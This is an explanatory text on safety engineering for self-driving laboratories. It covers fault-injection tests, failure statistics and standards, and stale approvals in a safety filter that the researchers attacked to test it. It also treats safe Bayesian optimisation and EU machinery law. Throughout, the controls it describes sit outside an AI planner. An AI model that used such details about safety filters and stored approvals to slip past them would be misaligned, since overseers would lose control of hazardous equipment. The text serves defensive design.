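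The scanner, message system, operating system and motors remained unverified. The prototype's safety agent also shared its scanner and computer with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job.

Formal verification is more useful for logic that combines many conditions, such as rules about doors, locks and the order of steps. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have about a million combinations, which is too many to test by hand but manageable for a model checker. Forty have about a trillion, so it makes sense to keep the verified part small.

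### A test plan for the heated block

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. For the heated block, a basic plan might include:

| Test | What the testers do | Expected response | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | Request 69.9, 70.0, 70.1 and 300 °C, then leave the number out | The controller accepts the first two and refuses the rest | Accepted targets, heater current and highest liquid temperature |
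| Sensor failure | Disconnect the main sensor, then make it report 40 °C while the block heats | The heater turns off after the disconnection; with the false reading, the trip cuts the power at 74 °C | Time until the current reaches zero, and highest liquid temperature |
| Delayed messages | Hold back the "door closed" signal for 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds | The controller treats a reading more than 1 second old as missing and does not start the heater | Age of the oldest reading it accepts |
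| Wrong coordinates | Move the target position by 20 mm, then reverse the sign of one coordinate | The arm refuses a position outside its permitted zone, and stops on contact if the error is inside it | Smallest clearance, and force on a dummy block |
| Dropped vial | Release an empty vial while the arm carries it | The arm stops before the block, the heater stays off, and a person gets an alert | Time from drop to alert, and the vial's recorded location |
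| Power loss | Cut the mains with the arm in the doorway and the block at 70 °C | The brakes hold the arm, the gripper keeps the vial, and the heater stays off until a person resets it | Distance the arm sags, and the state of each device after restart |
| Conflicting commands | Have one program close the door while another sends the arm through it | The controller accepts one command and refuses the other | Number of times it accepts both, checked against video |

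A separate thermometer should record the liquid's temperature, since the controller's sensor cannot detect its own error. Water is safer than ethanol for early tests, but ethanol warms about twice as fast as the same volume of water under the same heating, so a delay that is harmless with water may be too long for ethanol.

The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. If the main sensor's reading sticks at 25 °C, the controller keeps heating to reach its target, whereas if it sticks at 70 °C, the controller supplies little heat and the block may slowly cool. Repeating the seven tests at ten moments with each of three loads takes 210 runs, so it is worth automating them on the hardware-in-the-loop setup.

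Late messages can also corrupt data. In *La Agente Óptima*, messages to and from an instrument that measures liquid droplets carry no identifiers, so a late result could go to the wrong experiment. The software therefore runs one experiment at a time and checks that the mixture listed in each result matches the one it requested. This check could still accept a late result from an earlier run of the same mixture, so the tests should include repeated mixtures.

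Most of these tests are safe to run on the real block with water and empty vials. The false sensor reading test is an exception, because the block will overheat if the trip fails. Testers should first run it on a simulated block, then on the real one with a second cut-off in place.

### Automated searches for failures

People tend to test the faults they can think of. Automated search, or falsification, looks for other conditions that make the system fail. The software runs a simulated test, scores how close it came to a limit, and uses the score to choose the next test. For the heated block:

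score = 77 °C − highest liquid temperature

A program that peaks at 71 °C scores 6, and one that peaks at 76 °C scores 1. The search tries more programs like the second, and a score below zero means it has found a failure.

A genetic algorithm keeps the lowest-scoring tests, combines their settings and adds small random changes. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) also describes methods that add a disturbance at each step of a run instead of choosing every input at the start. Engineers have begun to use such searches on commercial machines, including the four-legged robot in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025).

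*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to choose tests for a simulated eye-surgery robot. The robot had to withdraw a needle through a small entry port without touching the surrounding tissue. Each test began with a different needle direction and depth. The researchers divided the possible starting positions into 5,075 cells and sorted the failures into seven patterns, such as the needle leaving the eye safely and then touching tissue from outside.

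| Choice of tests | Runs | Runs that failed | Cells visited | Failure patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 × 4,603 | 3.39% | 52% on average | 6 |
| One test per cell | 5,075 | 9.0% | 100% | 3 |
| Genetic search | 4 × 4,603 | 89.49% | 12% on average | 7 |

The search was designed to return to conditions where failures were likely, so the 89.49% is not the rate at which the robot would fail in use. Random tests estimate that rate better, provided their conditions match real use.

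Tests that visited every cell found only three of the seven failure patterns, because two starting positions in the same cell can lead to different failures. Testing can therefore reach 100% coverage and still miss whole types of accident.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the controller with an older version with a known defect, which appeared only when two motors were near their limits. The old version failed 3.33% of random tests and the repaired one 3.39%, so the repair seemed to make no difference. The genetic search ran 13 to 14 times as many tests near those motor limits. In that search, the old version failed 91.26% of the time and the repaired one 89.49%. That difference is consistent with a successful repair, although the researchers could not tell which individual failures came from the defect. All of these tests were simulated.

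### What failure-free runs can prove

Suppose each run has a probability p of a dangerous failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The rule used earlier for tests of an AI planner gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate per run after 300 clean runs. If one of those runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a laboratory more autonomy after enough runs without an incident, "typically hundreds". A few hundred clean runs are weak evidence for leaving a dangerous process unattended, because at 50 runs a day, a 1% failure rate would mean a dangerous failure every two days on average.

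For equipment that runs continuously, the same calculation uses operating hours. To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a laboratory needs about 3 million failure-free hours, or roughly 340 years. A hundred identical instruments could accumulate these hours in 3.4 years, but few laboratories have that many.

Aircraft engineers face a much larger version of the problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

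Protective devices that act only occasionally are easier to test because their failures are measured per demand. A machine that opens and closes a door interlock once a minute can test it 3,000 times in 50 hours. If the interlock passes every test, the upper bound on its failure probability is 0.1% per demand. But rapid testing does not reproduce years of corrosion or dust, so the result applies best to a new interlock.

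#### When the runs are not comparable

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figures and warn that they hold only under strict conditions. One is that the testers detect every failure. If they detect only half, 300 runs with no observed failures support an upper bound of 2% on the failure probability, not 1%.

Runs that share a cause of failure also provide less evidence. Suppose a laboratory does 300 runs in ten batches of 30, and a calibration at the start of each batch determines whether all 30 are safe. It has then tested only ten calibrations, and the bound is about 26%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

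Future inputs must also have the same distribution as the tested ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be "identical" rather than "similar", and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. If the test inputs never triggered that mode but a new application occasionally does, the software can fail repeatedly despite a perfect record.

A changing AI planner easily breaks this condition. Suppose the arm fails half the time it handles a tall vial. If one planner uses tall vials in 1% of runs, 0.5% of its runs will fail, and there is a 22% chance that 300 test runs will show no failures. If its replacement uses tall vials in 40% of runs, 20% will fail, even though the arm and its controller are the same. A planner that learns from each result creates another problem, because each run then depends on earlier ones.

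Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure rate, and point out that a changing rate would require even more testing. The laboratory can avoid some of that extra testing by testing the controller directly, with the worst commands any planner could send, and keeping separate results for tall and short vials. Those results remain useful when the planner changes, unlike an overall failure rate from ordinary runs.

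### What safety standards use instead

Since nobody can test a heater for 340 years, safety standards combine evidence about its parts with rules for designing the whole.

ISO 13849 applies to the safety functions of machine controls, such as "cut the heater's power at 74 °C". It gives each function a performance level from a to e. Level d, for instance, corresponds to 0.1 to 1 dangerous failures per million hours. Designers estimate this rate from how often the components fail dangerously, whether a second channel can take over, how many faults the system detects automatically, and how well the design prevents one cause from disabling both channels.

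Suppose a relay sticks closed once in 100 years on average, or about 1.1 times per million hours. One relay is therefore not quite good enough for level d. Two relays in series can each cut the power, and a daily check finds any that has stuck. If they fail independently, both are stuck at once at a rate of about:

rate² × time between checks = (1.1 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

But if 2% of relay failures affect both, perhaps because the cabinet overheats, this adds about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, roughly 700 times as much. Using two different types of relay, or moving one out of the cabinet, would then improve safety more than adding a third identical relay. (This is a simplified calculation. The standard has its own tables and conditions.)

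IEC 61508 is a broader standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes its approach as measuring risk and reducing it to an acceptable level, instead of trying to find and remove every danger. The standard uses four safety integrity levels (SILs), with failure targets per hour for functions that work continuously and per demand for those that act rarely.

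For a rarely used trip, the time between tests can matter as much as the quality of the parts:

average chance of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If the trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years and staff test it annually, it will fail on about 0.5% of demands. A weekly test reduces this to about 0.01%. To achieve the rate of one failure per 1,000 demands used earlier for the temperature limit, staff would need to test the trip about every ten weeks.

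Neither calculation covers design errors. Software does not wear out, and if both channels run the same faulty code, both will fail on the same input. The standards also require controls on the development process, such as written requirements, independent reviews, restrictions on programming methods, planned tests and records of every change. These controls get stricter as the level rises.

Ladkin and Littlewood criticize IEC 61508 for setting a reliability target for the whole safety function without requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share. They think such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few adequate ones. A SIL claim for software is therefore mainly evidence of careful development, not a measured failure rate.

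The ratings also apply only to the safety function, so a high rating for the trip doesn't cover the AI planner or show whether 74 °C is the right setting.

IEC 61010 covers electrical equipment for measurement, control and laboratory use, and adds requirements for the instrument itself, including protection against electric shock, burns, fire, moving parts and escaping liquids or gases. It has separate parts for heating equipment, centrifuges and automatic laboratory equipment. Testers apply faults one at a time, such as a stopped fan or a bypassed temperature controller, and check that the equipment does not become dangerous.

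This makes a compliant heated block a better starting point than a homemade one, because the manufacturer has already done some of the fault injection. But the manufacturer cannot test every mixture a laboratory might put in the block, or every arm that might load it, so the laboratory still has to test its own 70 °C limit and the connection between the arm and the door.

### Measuring performance

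Four measures are particularly useful for comparing controllers:

- Missed hazards are the share of dangerous commands or conditions that the controller fails to stop.
- False blocks are the share of safe commands that it refuses or interrupts.
- Response time runs from the start of the hazard until the equipment has stopped causing it.
- Coverage is the share of the intended conditions that the tests include.

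*Safe-SDL* uses "coverage" differently, to mean the share of the intended operating space in which the laboratory can work safely. A laboratory could test every condition and find only half of them safe, so a report should state which meaning it uses.

Response time is easy to understate. The trip might send its signal in 50 milliseconds while the hot block keeps warming the liquid for another minute, so the highest temperature the liquid reaches is more useful than the electronic delay. A report should also give the longest response time and the number of tests, since an average of 0.1 seconds can include one response of 5 seconds.

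Missed hazards and false blocks usually trade off against each other. Suppose software predicts the peak temperature of each heating program and blocks any program predicted to exceed a cut-off. Safe programs actually peak at 70 °C and dangerous ones at 80 °C. The prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of either 4 or 2 °C.

| Cut-off | Missed hazards, 4-degree error | False blocks, 4-degree error | Missed hazards, 2-degree error | False blocks, 2-degree error |
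|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 °C | 31% | 2% | 16% | less than 0.01% |
| 75 °C | 11% | 11% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 72 °C | 2% | 31% | less than 0.01% | 16% |

Percentages alone can obscure how many safe programs are blocked for each hazard caught, because most programs are safe. Suppose 100 programs in 100,000 are dangerous. With the 4-degree error, lowering the cut-off from 75 to 72 °C reduces missed hazards from about 11 to 2 but increases false blocks from about 10,600 to 30,800. That may be worthwhile if each missed hazard could injure someone, but probably not if it would only spoil a sample.

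Improving the prediction is better than moving the cut-off. With the 2-degree error and a cut-off of 75 °C, the software would miss fewer than one dangerous program on average and block about 620 safe ones.

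## Keeping the envelope up to date

A safety test applies to the equipment as it was on the day of the test. If someone later moves the heated block 5 cm to reach a power socket, the arm's map of the bench will be wrong, even though the arm, its program and its limits have not changed.

| Change | First sign | Assumption that may now be false | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves an instrument | A camera finds a reference mark in the wrong place | The map of obstacles | Slow approaches to nearby boundaries, and a simulation of stored routes |
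| New gripper | Its identification chip or weight does not match the record | Length, weight and contact area | Reach, stopping distance, contact force and spilling |
| Worn joint | Stopping distances or motor currents creep up | Braking rate and accuracy of position | Full-speed stops with the heaviest load, and a power cut |
| Drifting temperature sensor | It disagrees with a reference thermometer | The allowance for sensor error | Calibration at several temperatures, and the independent trip |
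| New reagent | Its barcode is not on the approved list | Boiling point, heat of reaction and compatibility | Calorimetry, then any test that relied on the old values |
| Firmware update | The device reports a new version number | Response time, units, default settings and built-in cut-offs | Boundary values, lost messages and restart after a power cut |
| New AI planner | Commands fall in ranges that earlier planners seldom used | That the tested conditions match real use | Controller tests in those ranges, then supervised runs |

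The controller can catch several of these changes at start-up by comparing each device's version number, the gripper's identity and the reagent barcodes with the approved list. It does not start if anything differs. Wear and drift are harder to catch because they happen gradually, so someone has to measure them on a schedule.

The 70 °C limit for ethanol allows for a sensor that reads up to 5 degrees low. A sensor that reads 1 degree low today and drifts by another half a degree a month will use up that allowance in eight months. Calibrating it every four months leaves room for faster drift. If staff find during a calibration that the sensor reads 7 degrees low, the liquid could have reached 77 °C at the 70 °C limit, and 79 °C with the heater's 2-degree overshoot. Ethanol boils at about 78 °C, so staff also need to review every run since the last good calibration.

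Some experiments can recalibrate themselves. Wang and colleagues report that in the trapped-ion experiment at Duke University, the agent's program for one measurement scanned the laser's frequency at the start of each session to track slow drift. A person still had to realign the laser beam when it drifted, because the apparatus cannot steer it automatically.

A new planner can expose a limit that was wrong from the beginning. Suppose the arm's permitted zone includes a high shelf that the old planner never used, and the arm brakes poorly at full stretch. The problem will appear when a planner first uses the shelf. The controller can record the ranges that staff have tested and call in a person when a command first goes outside them, even if the command is within every limit.

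### Fitting a longer gripper

Suppose a laboratory wants a longer gripper to reach into a deep centrifuge. The present gripper's tip is 10 cm from the wrist axis. The new one extends to 16 cm and weighs 0.4 kg more.

The request lists the part, the reason and the person responsible. Before anyone fits the gripper, staff withdraw the planner's permission to move the arm. Slowing the arm would not be enough, because the controller's software still has the old length. The controller would stop the arm when it calculated that the tip was 2 cm from the fume hood's glass door, but the real tip would already be 4 cm past the surface of the glass.

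Staff then measure the new tip's position, update the arm's collision shape and recalculate the margins:

| Quantity | Old gripper | New gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Tip speed when the wrist turns at 2 radians per second | 0.20 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Fastest wrist rotation that keeps the tip under 0.25 m/s | 2.5 radians per second | 1.6 radians per second |
| Assumed braking rate | 1.0 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
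| Braking distance from 0.25 m/s | 3.1 cm | 3.9 cm |
| Permitted speed for brief contact with a trapped hand | 0.34 m/s | 0.33 m/s |

The extra weight barely changes the contact speed, because the speed depends on the square root of the arm's effective mass, which rises only from 9 to 9.4 kg. The length matters much more. Narrower fingers could matter even more, since they would concentrate the force on a smaller area of skin.

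The 0.8 m/s² figure is an estimate until someone measures it. Staff test the arm by stopping it from full speed with the heaviest permitted vial, moving it towards a dummy pane in place of the glass door, pressing its gripper against a force gauge, having it carry an open beaker, and cutting its power. If the arm takes 4.5 cm to stop instead of 3.9 cm, they revisit the calculation. They don't need to repeat the heater tests as long as none of the heater's limits depends on the gripper.

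A second person then approves the change. Du and colleagues recommend a similar sequence of evaluation, expert review, a version number and approval for updates to what an agent has learned, with a defined way to undo them. They also warn that an agent's memory of an approval must not replace the official record. For example, an agent's notes might contain "long gripper approved" from a discussion that covered only buying the gripper.

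The release gives the whole set of limits a new version number, say 8 instead of 7. Its record lists the gripper's identity, the geometry, the firmware versions, the test results and the approver's name. All the controllers switch to version 8 together while the arm is parked, so that none uses the old length while another uses the new one.

A rollback has to include the hardware. If version 8 causes trouble and someone restores version 7 with the long gripper still on the arm, the 6 cm error returns. The controller should therefore not load version 7 until it detects the short gripper.

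### Tightening and widening

A laboratory can usually tighten a limit at once. If the heater's limit drops from 70 to 60 °C, every temperature still allowed is within the tested range. Raising it from 70 to 80 °C would allow temperatures that nobody has tested, so that change needs new evidence first. It makes sense to let any staff member tighten a limit but to require the approval process for widening one. Restoring the old limit after a temporary reduction also counts as widening, unless someone has found and fixed the reason for the reduction.

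Tightening a limit can still cause harm if it affects work in progress. The flask reaction runs at 60 °C and must stay above 55 °C, because a colder flask lets unreacted reagent build up. If a new maximum of 50 °C took effect during a run, the controller could not satisfy both limits, and cooling the flask while the pump was running would make the build-up worse. Similarly, an arm may be inside a zone when it becomes forbidden, and a barrier filter might then push the arm out through a row of vials. The controller should apply the new limit to new runs immediately and use a tested fallback to bring current runs to a safe state.

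### Approvals that outlive a limit

In the Duke system, a correct new limit can fail to take effect because the safety filter stores a fingerprint of each program it approves and lets later identical copies skip the simulation.

Suppose the operator limits a laser's amplitude to 0.8, and a program that uses 0.7 passes the check. The operator later finds that 0.7 can damage an optical component and lowers the limit to 0.6. A new program that requests 0.7 fails, but the old one still matches its stored fingerprint, so it can run.

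According to Wang and colleagues, stored approvals do not expire. The filter does not detect changed limits or identify which approvals they affect, so the operator has to invalidate those approvals by hand. The researchers describe this as a deliberate division of responsibility, chosen because simulating every program again after each change would be impractical during routine tuning. When they attacked the filter to test it, stored approvals did not transfer to modified programs, so the storage itself worked as designed.

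An alternative is to store each approval with the version of the limits that produced it:

| | Manual invalidation | Approval tied to a version |
|---|---|---|
| After the limit drops to 0.6 | The operator finds and cancels the old approvals | Old approvals no longer match |
| If the operator forgets | The program can run at 0.7 | The filter simulates the program again and blocks it |
| Main cost | The operator's time and attention | One simulation per program, when someone next submits it |
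| Remaining weakness | Human memory | A change that does not produce a new version number |

Tying approvals to versions is safer, and it avoids most of the repeated simulation that worried the Duke team, because programs that nobody uses again never need another run. It avoids less if the limits change often. With 30 programs in regular use and 20 changes a day, the filter might run 600 simulations a day. It could avoid many of them by storing the highest value that each program sent to each device. After a change, it would only have to compare that value with the new limit, for example 0.7 with 0.6. This shortcut works for simple limits as long as the simulator has not changed, so the version should cover the simulator and the device settings too.

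The filter also has to check the version when the program starts. Otherwise, a program could receive its permit at 10:00, wait in a queue while the operator tightened the limit at 10:05, and run at 10:10 under the old limit. Permits that people issue need the same check. At Duke these persist from one session to the next, so an old one can remain valid after the reason for it has gone.

### Learning which settings are safe

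Conservative limits exclude many useful settings, and testing each one by hand is slow. Bayesian optimisation finds good settings in few experiments. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses earlier results to predict the outcome at an untested setting and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The ordinary method may test a dangerous setting to learn more about it, so a variant called safe Bayesian optimisation tests only settings that the model predicts will stay within a limit.

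Suppose a reaction must stay below 90 °C, and the software chooses the feed time and the jacket temperature. It permits a test only if:

predicted peak + 2 × standard deviation ≤ 90 °C

A setting with a predicted peak of 82 ± 3 °C passes because 82 + 6 is 88, while one at 85 ± 4 °C fails because 85 + 8 is 93. If the errors are normally distributed, the first has about a 0.4% chance of exceeding 90 °C and the second about 11%.

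After each experiment, the software updates the model and recalculates the permitted settings. Tests near the refused setting might reduce its uncertainty from 4 to 2 degrees. If the prediction stayed at 85 °C, the total would be 89 °C and the setting would pass. The permitted region therefore grows outwards from settings that have already worked, while the 90 °C limit stays the same. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes the problem as finding unknown safe settings under a known limit. The method cannot detect that the limit should have been 80 °C.

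Early versions of safe Bayesian optimization treated safety as a minimum level of performance. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) introduced a version with several safety limits separate from performance, because safety and performance often conflict. A chemistry laboratory needs this separation, since the setting with the highest yield may also be the hottest.

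#### The assumptions

The software needs at least one setting that is already known to be safe, and it may miss better settings. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that the method can find only the best point reachable from the initial safe region. If a second safe region lies beyond a dangerous one, the software will never reach it.

The temperature also has to change smoothly as the settings change, at roughly the rate the model assumes. This requirement is a serious problem in chemistry, because a reaction that is stable at one feed rate can run away at a slightly higher one. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) uses a reactor's temperature limit as an example of where the method would help, but it also describes 2019 research in which badly chosen model settings led to safety violations.

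The margin needs its own justification. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports that practical versions of the method typically replace the uncertainty bounds with rules of thumb that invalidate the safety guarantees. Two standard deviations is a rule of thumb unless someone has derived it for the specific problem. A setting exactly at that margin has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. In 50 such tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would be 68%.

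Each additional limit weakens the guarantee further. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) guarantees that each proposed setting satisfies all q of its limits with probability at least (1 − δ)^q, where δ is the permitted chance of error for each limit. With four limits and a 5% chance of error for each, the guaranteed probability is only 81%.

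Finally, the software must judge safety by the quantity that makes the reaction dangerous. In the flask reaction, that is the temperature the flask could reach if the cooling failed, which the software would have to predict. If it learned only from the thermometer, it would record a feed that was far too fast as safe, and try an even faster one.

#### A chemistry experiment with fixed limits

*Autonomous optimization of continuous-flow diazo intermediates synthesis* (2026) describes a physical system for making diazo compounds, which are useful but unstable. The system used Bayesian optimisation to adjust the temperature, pressure and acid concentration in a very small reactor, and the time the chemicals spent there. An infrared instrument monitored the reaction as it ran. Temperature and pressure monitoring kept the system within limits the researchers had set in advance.

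The software in this experiment learned better reaction conditions but did not widen the safety limits, which is sensible for unstable compounds. There appears to be no published trial in which software learned the boundary of a chemistry laboratory's safe settings on physical equipment. *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (2025) compares four types of method and says that understanding of how well they work in process engineering remains limited.

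*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study in which safe Bayesian optimisation reduced violations by about 80% when tuning isotope separation. If the ordinary method would have broken a limit 50 times, the safe one would still break it about ten times. That may be acceptable when a violation only spoils a product, but not when it bursts a vessel.

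A laboratory could use the method within a validated outer limit and leave the independent trip in place. When the search ends, staff can freeze the settings it found, test them again and release them as a new version. The learning software should not be able to change the outer limit.

### Near-misses and quiet logs

A near-miss is an event that caused no harm but could have, such as an arm that stopped 2 mm from a flask instead of the usual 20. For each one, the log should record the command, the sensor readings, the version of the limits and how close the system came to harm. The reviewer then looks for the cause. If a worn brake made the arm stop late, the reviewer needs to recheck every limit that depends on stopping distance, including those for places where the arm has not come close to anything.

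Prediction errors can give an earlier warning. Suppose an independent thermometer shows that the heated block's peak temperatures were 0.2 degrees above the simulation in March, 0.9 in April and 1.7 in May. If the model's error allowance is 3 degrees, at this rate the error will exceed it in July, so staff have time to find the cause. The thermometer must be independent because, if the controller's own sensor drifts low, its readings will still match the simulation while the liquid gets hotter.

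Blocked commands need to be classified before anyone draws conclusions from them, because a sudden increase could mean that a new planner is requesting dangerous actions, that it is requesting harmless actions near a cautious limit, or that a sensor has failed. A person can classify a random sample and review every blocked command that could have injured someone. If most turn out to be harmless, that is a reason to collect evidence for a wider limit, but it doesn't show that the wider limit is safe, since none of those commands ran.

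A log may contain no alarms even when something is wrong. Suppose someone enters 80 °C instead of 70 °C as the limit for ethanol, and the planner happens to request 60 to 65 °C in 500 runs. The log contains no alarms because those runs never tested the wrong limit. A sensor that reads low also produces fewer alarms as the danger grows. Alarms may also be missing because the logging software has crashed, or because staff have stopped filing reports that each take an hour of paperwork.

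To interpret a low count, staff need to know how often the system came near the limit and whether the alarm still works. They can test the alarm every week by sending a command just above the limit and checking that the controller refuses it and logs the refusal.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Changes to a machine can also have legal consequences. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026, but a later note to the Northern Ireland Assembly still gives the same starting date.

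#### Whether it covers a laboratory

The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A rig that a university builds for a six-month project would probably be excluded. A standard commercial arm in a permanent self-driving laboratory probably would not, because it is neither specially designed for research nor used temporarily. The Regulation's definitions set no time limit for "temporary", so a laboratory that has used a custom machine for three years should get legal advice. Workplace safety law still applies to excluded machines.

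Under the Regulation, anyone who makes machinery and puts it into service for their own use is a manufacturer, so the rules can still apply to equipment built for internal use. The Regulation also treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. A laboratory that connects an arm, a centrifuge and a capping machine to one controller may therefore be the manufacturer of the combined system.

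#### Substantial modifications

A physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use is a "substantial modification" only if it meets three conditions. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

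Anyone who makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. They have to assess its conformity and declare on their own responsibility that it complies.

The longer gripper would probably not count if the arm's manufacturer had planned for grippers of that size. Even if not, new geometry and a lower speed might control the risk without a new protective device. If the gripper carried exposed needles and the laboratory had to add a light curtain and rewire the safety controller, the change would probably count. Replacing the AI planner is less likely to count if all the safety limits lie outside it and stay the same. These are interpretations of the definition, and no court or regulator has tested them on a self-driving laboratory.

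Equipment lawfully on the market before 20 January 2027 can remain on sale under the old rules, but a later substantial modification could bring the modified machine under the new ones.

#### Safety functions that learn

The Regulation requires stricter assessment for safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to such systems when they are built into a machine. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, must take part in the assessment, so the manufacturer cannot declare compliance based only on its own checks.

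Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms. A system that keeps learning to detect people and stops the arm when they approach would clearly risk falling into this category. It is less clear whether the category includes a neural network that stopped learning before its release. A fixed speed limit does not learn, so the file of limits that The Next Web discussed would not need this assessment merely because an AI agent reads it. A file that a laboratory writes only for itself may not be a separate safety component either, since the definition covers components placed on the market independently.

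Under the technical requirements, the manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This rule would be hard to reconcile with learning software that widens its own safety limit during a run, but easier to reconcile with software that searches within a fixed limit.

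The machine must also be able to identify the software it needs for safety and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. It must keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. Their software-based safety systems must record data about safety decisions and keep it for a year.

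The Digital Omnibus requires the European Commission to add rules for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, the aim is to spare manufacturers a second assessment under the EU's AI Act while keeping the Act's requirements. EUROGIP adds that the practical effect will depend on what the new rules contain.

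The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. According to its introductory text, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so systems meant solely for automation or better performance do not qualify. On that reading, the definition would exclude a planner that only chooses experiments but could cover an AI model that a laboratory supplier sells to detect dangerous mixtures.
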